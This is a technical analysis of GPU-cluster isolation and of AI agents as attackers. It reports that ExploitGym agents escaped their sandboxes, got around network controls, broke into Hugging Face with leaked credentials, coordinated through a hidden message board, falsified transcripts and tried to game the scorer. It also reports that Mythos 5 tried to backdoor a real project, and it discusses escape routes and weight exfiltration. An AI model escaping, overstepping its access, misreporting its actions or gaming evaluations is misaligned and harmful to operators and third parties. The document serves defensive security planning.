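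His table lists CVE-2025-23359, one of the Container Toolkit flaws, as fully blocked. That is right if it means the flaw can't expose the host's files. But if an operator runs the vulnerable toolkit inside the guest, an attacker could still use the flaw against other containers in that guest.

### What passthrough leaves exposed

A tenant who controls the guest's kernel can communicate with the GPU more directly than a container can. To exploit some of NVIDIA's flaws, an attacker must already have high privileges, which helps protect a host that runs ordinary containers. But a tenant with a virtual machine often has those privileges in the guest from the start. The GPU's firmware therefore has to withstand input from an attacker who can bypass the kernel driver's checks.

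The IOMMU protects the host and the other guests from the GPU, but it doesn't protect a guest from its own GPU. When a new tenant gets the GPU, the IOMMU has to let the GPU reach that tenant's memory. If the previous tenant had altered the GPU's firmware in a way that survived a reset, the GPU could read the new tenant's data and the IOMMU wouldn't block it.

The reset between tenants therefore has to clear the GPU's memory and return its firmware and settings to a known state. If the reset fails, the operator should keep the GPU out of service. An attack that survives a successful reset would be much harder than one on the kernel driver, since the attacker would also have to defeat the GPU's protection against unauthorised firmware.

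Passthrough also removes the shared NVIDIA driver that lets tenants learn about each other by measuring its delays. But tenants in separate virtual machines may still compete for the host's processors and memory, and their GPUs may share NVLink connections unless the operator separates them.

### How much passthrough slows AI work

IBM has tested passthrough on Vela, a large AI cloud supercomputer described in *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024). Each node has eight A100 GPUs, and IBM runs the nodes as virtual machines so that staff can move them between training and other work within minutes.

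In one test by Gershon and colleagues, a translation model processed 147,000 words per second directly on the hardware and 140,000 in a virtual machine, a loss of about 5%. The loss was between zero and 5% in their other tests, which included BERT-Large and an 11-billion-parameter version of the T5 language model. In some tests the virtual machine was slightly faster. They attribute this to larger memory pages, which operators typically use for virtual machines but not for ordinary hosts. The comparison may therefore slightly understate the slowdown from virtualisation itself.

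To get these results, the team carefully tuned settings in the machine's firmware, the network cards, the hypervisor and the guest. For example, it matched the guest's processors and memory to the physical layout of the node, so that data took shorter paths to the GPUs. The tuned virtual machine had two to ten times the network performance of one with default settings. An operator who tried only the default settings could easily conclude that virtual machines are unsuitable for AI training.

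Virtual machines can use RDMA as well. IBM gave each guest virtual functions of the network cards, and the cards could transfer data directly to and from GPU memory. Gershon and colleagues tested data exchange among 1,024 GPUs. For large messages, direct transfers reached between 20 and 30 gigabytes per second, compared with about 6 for ordinary TCP connections. For 8-megabyte messages, they reached 2 gigabytes per second, compared with 0.2 for TCP. Direct transfers still worked well at up to 1,752 GPUs.

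This is good evidence that virtual machines can support large training jobs. It doesn't show how much virtualisation slows training across that many GPUs, because the comparison was between two ways of sending data rather than between virtual and physical machines. IBM also spent several years on research before it turned the feature on, and had to change almost every part of its cloud software.

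IBM's design also eases the conflict between direct GPU transfers and the IOMMU, which IBM kept enabled for passthrough. The design uses Address Translation Services, in which a network card gets the correct physical address from the IOMMU and then uses that address itself. But the IOMMU normally accepts addresses that a card marks as already translated, so the design depends more on the security of the card's firmware.

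Other measurements were less favourable. In *MaLV-OS*, Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) trained three models on a server with eight V100 GPUs, with and without a virtual machine. Training took 13% longer on average in the virtual machine. The largest slowdown was 37%, when a model that identifies kidney tumours in medical scans was trained on all eight GPUs.

Bitchebe and Balmau attribute the 37% to work on the host's processor, which has to prepare each scan before the GPU can use it. This preparation ran more slowly in the virtual machine. Adding GPUs speeds up the calculations but not the preparation, so the delay takes up a larger share of the total time.

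Suppose a job spends 10 minutes preparing data and then 80 minutes on calculations using one GPU. If a virtual machine makes the preparation take 50% longer, the job takes 95 minutes instead of 90, an increase of about 6%. With eight GPUs, the calculations take only 10 minutes, so the same 5-minute delay lengthens the job from 20 minutes to 25, an increase of 25%.

A separate test supports this explanation. *Performance analysis of mdx II* (2025) compared a virtual machine that filled a whole node of a Japanese research cloud with a physical machine at Kyoto University. The virtual machine calculated almost as fast but had 22% less memory throughput. The two machines had the same processors and type of memory but were not identical.

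| Test | What ran | Loss in a virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Gershon and colleagues | AI training on a tuned node with A100s | 0 to 5% |
| Bitchebe and Balmau | Three training jobs on one to eight V100s | 13% on average, 37% at worst |
| *Performance analysis of mdx II* | A memory test on a whole node | 22% |

Bitchebe and Balmau expected the slowdown to be larger on newer GPUs such as the A100, but IBM's results don't support this. IBM's tuning is a likely reason for the difference. The virtual machine in the V100 test also read its training data through a shared directory, which may have added some delay.

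A loss of about 5% is therefore realistic for AI jobs that spend most of their time on the GPU, if the operator can do the tuning. Jobs that prepare a lot of data on the CPU can lose much more.

### The shared manager in vGPU

Passthrough assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which can leave much of it idle. In the V100 test, the GPUs were busy between 18% and 62% of the time. NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share a GPU. Each virtual machine has its own kernel and copy of the NVIDIA driver.

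Unlike passthrough, vGPU also needs NVIDIA software on the host. This software, the Virtual GPU Manager, runs alongside the hypervisor, divides the GPU and handles requests from the guests. It is a shared component that every tenant can reach, much like the kernel driver on a container host.

NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September 2026 included a critical flaw in this manager on Linux, CVE-2026-47574, which HardverFokusz.hu reports is rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. Judging by the totals for each severity level, the bulletin's other vGPU flaws were 13 rated high and two rated medium. Security NEXT reports that none of the flaws in the ordinary driver was rated critical.

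Through an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-23284, a malicious guest could make the manager write past the end of a memory buffer (GCVE, 2025). This might let the guest run code in the manager, outside its own virtual machine. The US agency CISA had recorded no exploitation by 5 August 2025 but rated the possible technical impact as total.

A tenant's virtual machine is therefore a weaker boundary with vGPU than with passthrough. A flaw in the guest's driver still exposes only the guest, but a flaw in the vGPU manager could expose the host and everyone else on the GPU. Operators can fix known flaws by updating the manager, and those who choose vGPU to contain hostile code should treat these updates as urgently as hypervisor updates.

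Confidential computing mainly protects a tenant from the host. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it, and recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can also encrypt the data they exchange with the virtual machine. If an attacker escaped from one virtual machine and took over the host, this encryption could keep other tenants' data secret, but it wouldn't prevent the escape or stop the attacker from shutting down the other tenants' machines. Confidential computing also makes it harder for an operator to see what a suspicious job is doing.

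### What whole-node allocation leaves within reach

Whole-node allocation prevents a container escape from directly reaching other tenants' jobs, whether the flaw is in the driver, the GPU or the set-up software. It doesn't slow the job down or require new software.

An attacker who escapes can still take over the host's kernel, and the host has access to other parts of the cluster. Many clusters use a file system that relies on each node to report which user is making a request. An attacker with root on a node may be able to impersonate another user and read their files. Blocking requests from root doesn't prevent this, because root can switch to an ordinary user's account first.

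Whole-node allocation keeps an attacker away from other jobs' memory, but it may not protect other users' accounts. Clusters that run the Slurm scheduler commonly use an authentication service whose secret key is the same on every machine. An attacker who reads this key on one compute node may be able to impersonate other users throughout the cluster.

Operators can reduce these risks by giving each node access only to the files its current job needs, and by having the storage servers check a short-lived credential for each user. They can also keep administrators' passwords and keys off compute nodes. Partitioning the network can limit which machines the node can contact, as long as the attacker can't reach the system that configures the partitions.

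An attacker with root could also leave a hidden program on the host that waits for the next tenant's job. Restarting the node from a clean copy of the operating system would remove most such programs, but not malicious firmware in the GPU, the network card or the machine itself.

A node does no useful work during a clean restart. If a restart takes ten minutes and follows every job, a cluster loses about 8% of its capacity when jobs last two hours and 0.7% when they last a day. Operators could save time by restarting only after untrusted jobs. They could instead run each job in a new virtual machine that fills the node, then delete the virtual machine afterwards. An attacker would then have to escape from the virtual machine or alter firmware to affect the next tenant.

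Cloud companies that rent out whole physical machines use software to clean and reassign them. NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, the program with the built-in login credentials, automates this work. Security NEXT lists other flaws in it, including an important function that requires no authentication and improper checks of security certificates. An attacker who took over such software might be able to affect every machine it manages, including those with only one tenant.

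Whole-node allocation wastes GPUs on small jobs, but a large training job normally fills its nodes anyway and gets the protection for nothing.

### OpenShell and agents without a GPU

OpenShell is NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to give a sandboxed agent GPU access* (2026) explains that users can add a GPU with a single option while the other restrictions remain. The agent runs without administrator rights. Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel, limits which files the agent can open, and the agent's outgoing network connections pass through a program that checks them against a policy.

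These restrictions help stop an agent from reading private files or contacting an unauthorised server. NVIDIA also states that an agent "cannot escalate privileges through the GPU device", but it can't guarantee this, because OpenShell exposes the device inside a container and the agent's commands still reach a kernel driver. Two months later, NVIDIA disclosed five flaws in its Linux driver that might let an ordinary user run code with higher privileges or otherwise take control. An attacker who gained control of the kernel through such a flaw could switch off Landlock.

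On 25 August 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 18 flaws in OpenShell and a related product, NemoClaw. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that two of the OpenShell flaws had a severity score of 9.9.

One of them, CVE-2026-65093, could let an attacker escape from the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) classes it as an uncontrolled search path, meaning a program may look for a file it needs in a place an attacker can change. The other was in the interface for creating sandboxes, which, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026), had an incomplete list of inputs to reject. Both flaws affected Linux versions up to 0.0.33, and an attacker needed only low privileges to exploit them.

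Neither description mentions a GPU. Both flaws were in the sandbox software, so updating the NVIDIA driver wouldn't fix them, and they could affect agents that had no GPU access. A less severe flaw, CVE-2026-65092, let attackers bypass some network rules.

Many agents need answers from an AI model but don't need to run their own code on a GPU. OpenShell can send such an agent's requests to a model server that uses the GPU. The agent then needs no GPU device file and never sees the server's address or login credentials. This removes the most direct route to the GPU driver, and is probably the easiest strong protection to provide for agents that only write and run ordinary programs. It doesn't help an agent whose task is to train models or write GPU code.

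The model server also needs protection. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* describes a flaw in NemoClaw, which can run agents inside OpenShell and connect them to a local model. A malicious web page could reach the model server and change the model that the agent used. The attack didn't require an escape from OpenShell, because the server was outside the sandbox. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 8.1 and fixed it in August.

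### One driver flaw in five set-ups

Suppose a memory error in NVIDIA's kernel driver lets a program take over the kernel the driver runs in. The error is in a command that every CUDA program uses to allocate GPU memory, and the operator hasn't yet installed the fix. A tenant runs code written to exploit the error.

gVisor would forward this command because CUDA programs can't work without it. The exploit might still be harder to carry out, since attackers often use other system calls to prepare the kernel's memory and the sentry would handle many of those itself. If the error were in a command that nvproxy doesn't support, gVisor would block the attack completely.

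| Set-up | Can the code reach the flaw? | What the attacker gains | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container on a shared node | Yes | The host's kernel and every tenant's job on the node | Storage and network controls outside the node |
| gVisor on a shared node | Yes, through a forwarded command | The same, if the exploit works under gVisor | Storage and network controls outside the node |
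| Virtual machine with passthrough | Yes, in the guest's own driver | The guest's kernel and direct control of its GPU | The hypervisor, the IOMMU and the GPU's firmware and reset |
| Container on a whole node | Yes | The host's kernel, but no other tenant's running job | Storage and network controls, and cleaning before the next tenant |
| Sandbox without a GPU | No, unless it first takes over the model server | Nothing directly | The sandbox and the model server |

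## What changes when the workload is an AI system that may try to break out

An AI system can attack the GPU driver only if code under its control can reach the driver's device files. In most AI systems in use today, that code can't reach them because it runs in a different place from the model's calculations.

### Where a model computes and where it acts

A language model consists mainly of a huge set of numbers, called weights. Serving software loads the weights onto GPUs. For each request, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process. The serving software issues all the driver commands, and they are much the same whatever the text is about, so if a model wrote out a perfect attack on NVIDIA's driver, the attack would be output as text, not executed.

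In an AI agent, a control program connects the model to tools. When the model's text output includes a command, the program runs it and gives the model the result as new text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation. Such a sandbox needs a processor and memory but usually no GPU, and it can be in a different building from the GPUs that run the model.

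The shared driver matters most when the agent's own code has to run on a GPU.

| Workload | What runs on the GPU | Can the AI system's own code reach the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Serving software | No |
| Agent that browses, edits files or writes ordinary programs | Serving software | No, if its sandbox has no GPU |
| Hacking test on a simulated network | Serving software | Usually not |
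| Training a model to use tools | Training and serving software | No, if the model's actions run in separate sandboxes |
| Training run that uses AI-written code | Partly the AI system's code | Yes |
| Writing and tuning GPU programs | The AI system's code | Yes |
| Automated AI research | The AI system's code, often on many GPUs | Yes, and often the RDMA network too |

The operator decides whether agents' sandboxes are kept separate from the model server. GPU nodes often have idle processor cores, so operators may be tempted to run sandboxes on them. A sandbox container there may have no GPU device file, but it still shares a kernel with the model server, so any kernel flaw it can reach could expose the model.

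For some GPU research, operators can also run the agent in a sandbox without a GPU. The agent submits its code to a separate GPU machine, which runs the code and returns the results. The code still reaches a driver on that machine, but only during a short job, and the operator can wipe the machine afterwards.

An agent without direct GPU access might still reach a GPU through a flaw in the software that serves the model. The agent's requests pass through server code that interprets text, images and settings, and a bug there could let the agent run its own code inside the server, which already has the GPU's device files open. The agent would need a second flaw, in the driver or elsewhere, to take over the host, but not to steal the model, because the server must be able to read the weights.

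### How well the newest models can hack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate sections for corporate work, management and research, with signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on the machines. Each model started on a Linux virtual machine without login details for the network and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

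AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
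| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

Several conditions made the test easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. A set-up error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks better tools or larger budgets could improve their results.

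Zero Energy tested attacks on Windows systems, so it is only indirect evidence about Linux containers and GPU drivers. But the models it tested formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, and an attacker has to do similar work to turn a one-sentence security bulletin into a working exploit.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides more direct evidence because it includes attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of ability. One way to reach that level is to develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help.

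An attack doesn't need to be reliable if each attempt is cheap. Suppose each attempt to exploit a published driver flaw also cost $168, and one in 100 worked. An attacker would spend about $17,000 per success on average, which is little compared with the value of a leading AI model. But failed attacks on a kernel often crash the machine, so an operator should notice dozens of attempts on one cluster. An attacker with a similar machine elsewhere could avoid being noticed by practising there first.

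Patching speed also matters. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to patch flaws within hours rather than days. In the earlier 100-node example, even the emergency plan left each node exposed for 3.5 days, more than five times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Help Net Security also reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. If they do, anyone will be able to run such a model without a company's safeguards. Haigh added that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

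### Whether a capable model would attack

Models able to attack differ greatly in how often they do. In July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project during an AISI test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later replayed the run from one point. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

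Stronger isolation from the host would not have prevented this attack. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), AISI had given the agents open internet access, and they never tried to leave their sandbox. AISI has also published a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break out of container sandboxes.

The instructions and software around a model can make attacks much rarer. OpenAI found that using the system prompt and control software from its public products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during one hacking test by more than 100-fold. But a large cluster may run so many agents that some attacks still occur. If one run in 10,000 led to an attack, 100,000 runs would lead to about ten.

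### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test environment broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

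OpenAI gave each run its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python, and controlled network access separately. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's network that could fetch files from outside. All the agents shared this server.

OpenAI had meant a group of agents to work in isolation from each other, but they created a message board by writing messages in directory names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

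On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access in the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI hasn't explained how. The second agent then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it got around them by exploiting weaknesses in Artifactory.

Once online, agents found Hugging Face login credentials that people had accidentally made public. They uploaded specially crafted datasets that made Hugging Face's servers first reveal secrets and later run commands. The agents ran code on 41 servers and gained root on at least one machine and administrator-level access to a Kubernetes cluster. They went from running code in one container to having high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to InfoQ (2026).

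About 700 agents took part. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Many agents already had the correct answer but believed the scorer would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

The attack on Hugging Face's dataset servers is a warning for GPU clusters, because training jobs also load data from outside sources. If a data file can make the loading software run commands, its author may gain access to the GPU driver without having an account on the cluster. OpenAI does not attribute any step of the Hugging Face attack to a GPU driver.

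### A separate container escape

On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's environment escaped Artifactory's container through the Linux kernel it shared with its host. They found that the kernel had a recently published flaw, CVE-2026-53362, adapted a public exploit to that machine and gained root on the host. OpenAI doesn't attribute the escape to a GPU driver.

This is strong evidence that AI makes attackers more likely to use known flaws. The agents only had to notice that the kernel was vulnerable and make existing exploit code work on it. Adapting an exploit takes a skilled person several days, but security teams can no longer count on that effort to keep a published flaw from being used.

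The 19 July escape came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and was not part of it. Edera's *CYA*, which predates OpenAI's technical report, attributes the break-ins at both companies to shared kernels. That explanation fits the escape well, because a virtual machine would have confined the exploit to a guest's kernel. It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because the agents reached the internet through a package server, which they could also have exploited from inside a virtual machine.

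A separate kernel would have helped more at Hugging Face, where an agent used its cluster permissions to enter a privileged container and reach the host. But the agents had also stolen credentials for cloud accounts, source code and a private network, and a hypervisor can't stop an agent from logging in with valid credentials.

The agents gained root inside a customer's container on Modal, a cloud computing service, through an application that required no login. But Modal told OpenAI that the platform's isolation was not compromised.

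OpenAI has since required small virtual machines for all workloads in this research environment and removed Artifactory from it. Code that OpenAI considers high-risk or untrusted must also run behind two independent layers of network controls.

### What an intruder would find on a host

The 19 July escape shows how quickly one host can expose others. The agents found access tokens on the machine and read 956 secrets from a cloud service, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring software. They also gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster, which OpenAI had to rebuild completely.

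On an AI cluster, the model weights may be the most valuable data on the host. An attacker with root can usually read them from storage or memory, unless confidential computing protects them. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes. A covert channel between GPU tenants would take years to send that much, but an ordinary network connection at one gigabit per second would take about 19 minutes. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take 31 hours, giving the operator more time to notice.

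Keeping sandboxes and model servers on different hosts helps, because an agent that took over its sandbox's host would find no weights there. Automated AI research is riskier because the agent's code often needs direct access to the weights of the model it is studying. The agent could try to copy those weights without escaping the container, so limits on outgoing traffic also matter.

The attacker could also read or change other tenants' jobs on the same host. For an AI developer, a subtle change to training data or code could be worse than theft, because the developer might not notice it until after using the altered data or code to train a model.

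Logs are another target, since an intruder with root can alter any kept on the host. The ExploitGym agents tried to make their records misleading even without control of the logging system. METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents made one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. Both findings could be true if the logs accurately recorded what the agents submitted but not what the machine then did.

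Operators can protect logs by sending them straight to another machine, where the host can't change them. They also need a record made outside the container, such as a kernel log of which programs started, because the AI system's transcript may not be accurate.

### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. In an August 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, seven teams' AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports a cost of $152 per fix. Models have improved greatly since then.

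In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected technology companies and critical infrastructure providers access to its Mythos models to find and fix vulnerabilities. Another approach is to write a proof that a program has a stated property and have a computer check it. Such a proof can rule out a whole class of errors under stated conditions, whereas a search for vulnerabilities could still miss one.

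It is unclear whether Project Glasswing has covered any GPU drivers. AI-assisted searching, more work by people, or both may have contributed to the rise in NVIDIA's driver fixes during 2026.

A complete proof for NVIDIA's driver would be much harder than one for a typical library, because the driver serves many programs at once and depends on the behaviour of hardware and closed firmware. A more realistic first target would be the code that checks messages from the GPU. Proving that this code rejects every invalid size and position would address the weakness that GPUBreach used to take over the host.

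NVIDIA is best placed to do this work because it has the firmware's source code. AI can also help write a fix faster, but it doesn't shorten the wait for running jobs to finish.

Operators can use AI to check their own systems. AISI has used advanced models to look for configuration errors in its research platform, and OpenAI is developing similar tests for its research environments. Such a check could find a sandbox with an unnecessary GPU device file, a node with an old driver, or a password that a job can read.

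### Which workloads need their own kernel

Containers are probably enough for much of today's research. Known users run code they wrote or at least reviewed, and they would risk their accounts and careers by attacking the cluster. The July incidents suggest that a small team should look first at shared services, exposed credentials and excessive permissions, which caused most of the damage. Moving every job to virtual machines would take staff time away from those problems and could slow some jobs considerably.

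The case for a separate kernel is strongest when nobody can vouch for the code. An agent can write and run thousands of commands that no person reads, and vetting the user who started it is little help in predicting what it will do. OpenAI lost control of a host through a published kernel flaw even though it had containers, network controls and a security team.

Monitoring may not make up for a weak boundary either. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its network, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call responders advised there was no need to stop it. OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face, but an earlier alert would help only if the team then stopped the run.

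A hypervisor with few simulated devices gives a capable model much less code to search for flaws than a full Linux kernel with a GPU driver does. The model could still find flaws in the hypervisor, so Edera goes too far in arguing that a hardware-enforced boundary doesn't get weaker with more attempts or more capable models.

Ordinary research code, including AI-written code that a competent person has reviewed, can reasonably run in containers on patched nodes. Users with confidential data or valuable models should have nodes to themselves.

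Agents that only browse or write ordinary programs should run in virtual machines without GPUs, on different hosts from the model servers. They lose little by this, since they don't need fast GPU access. Any service they share, such as a package server, needs as much protection as the sandbox, because it may be easier to escape through.

The choice between a container and a virtual machine is less clear when an agent runs its own GPU code for a trusted user, with the model's normal safeguards on. A container may be acceptable if it has the whole node to itself and the node holds no reusable credentials, can contact only approved machines and gets a clean operating system afterwards. A virtual machine with GPU passthrough is safer and often not much slower.

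A container that shares the host's kernel isn't enough for hacking tests that need GPUs or for experimental models with reduced safeguards. AISI (2026) concluded after its own incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. On a GPU cluster, that means a virtual machine that takes up the whole node, with GPU passthrough and a restrictive IOMMU. A test that spans several nodes also needs its own network partition, because RDMA traffic would bypass the host's firewall.
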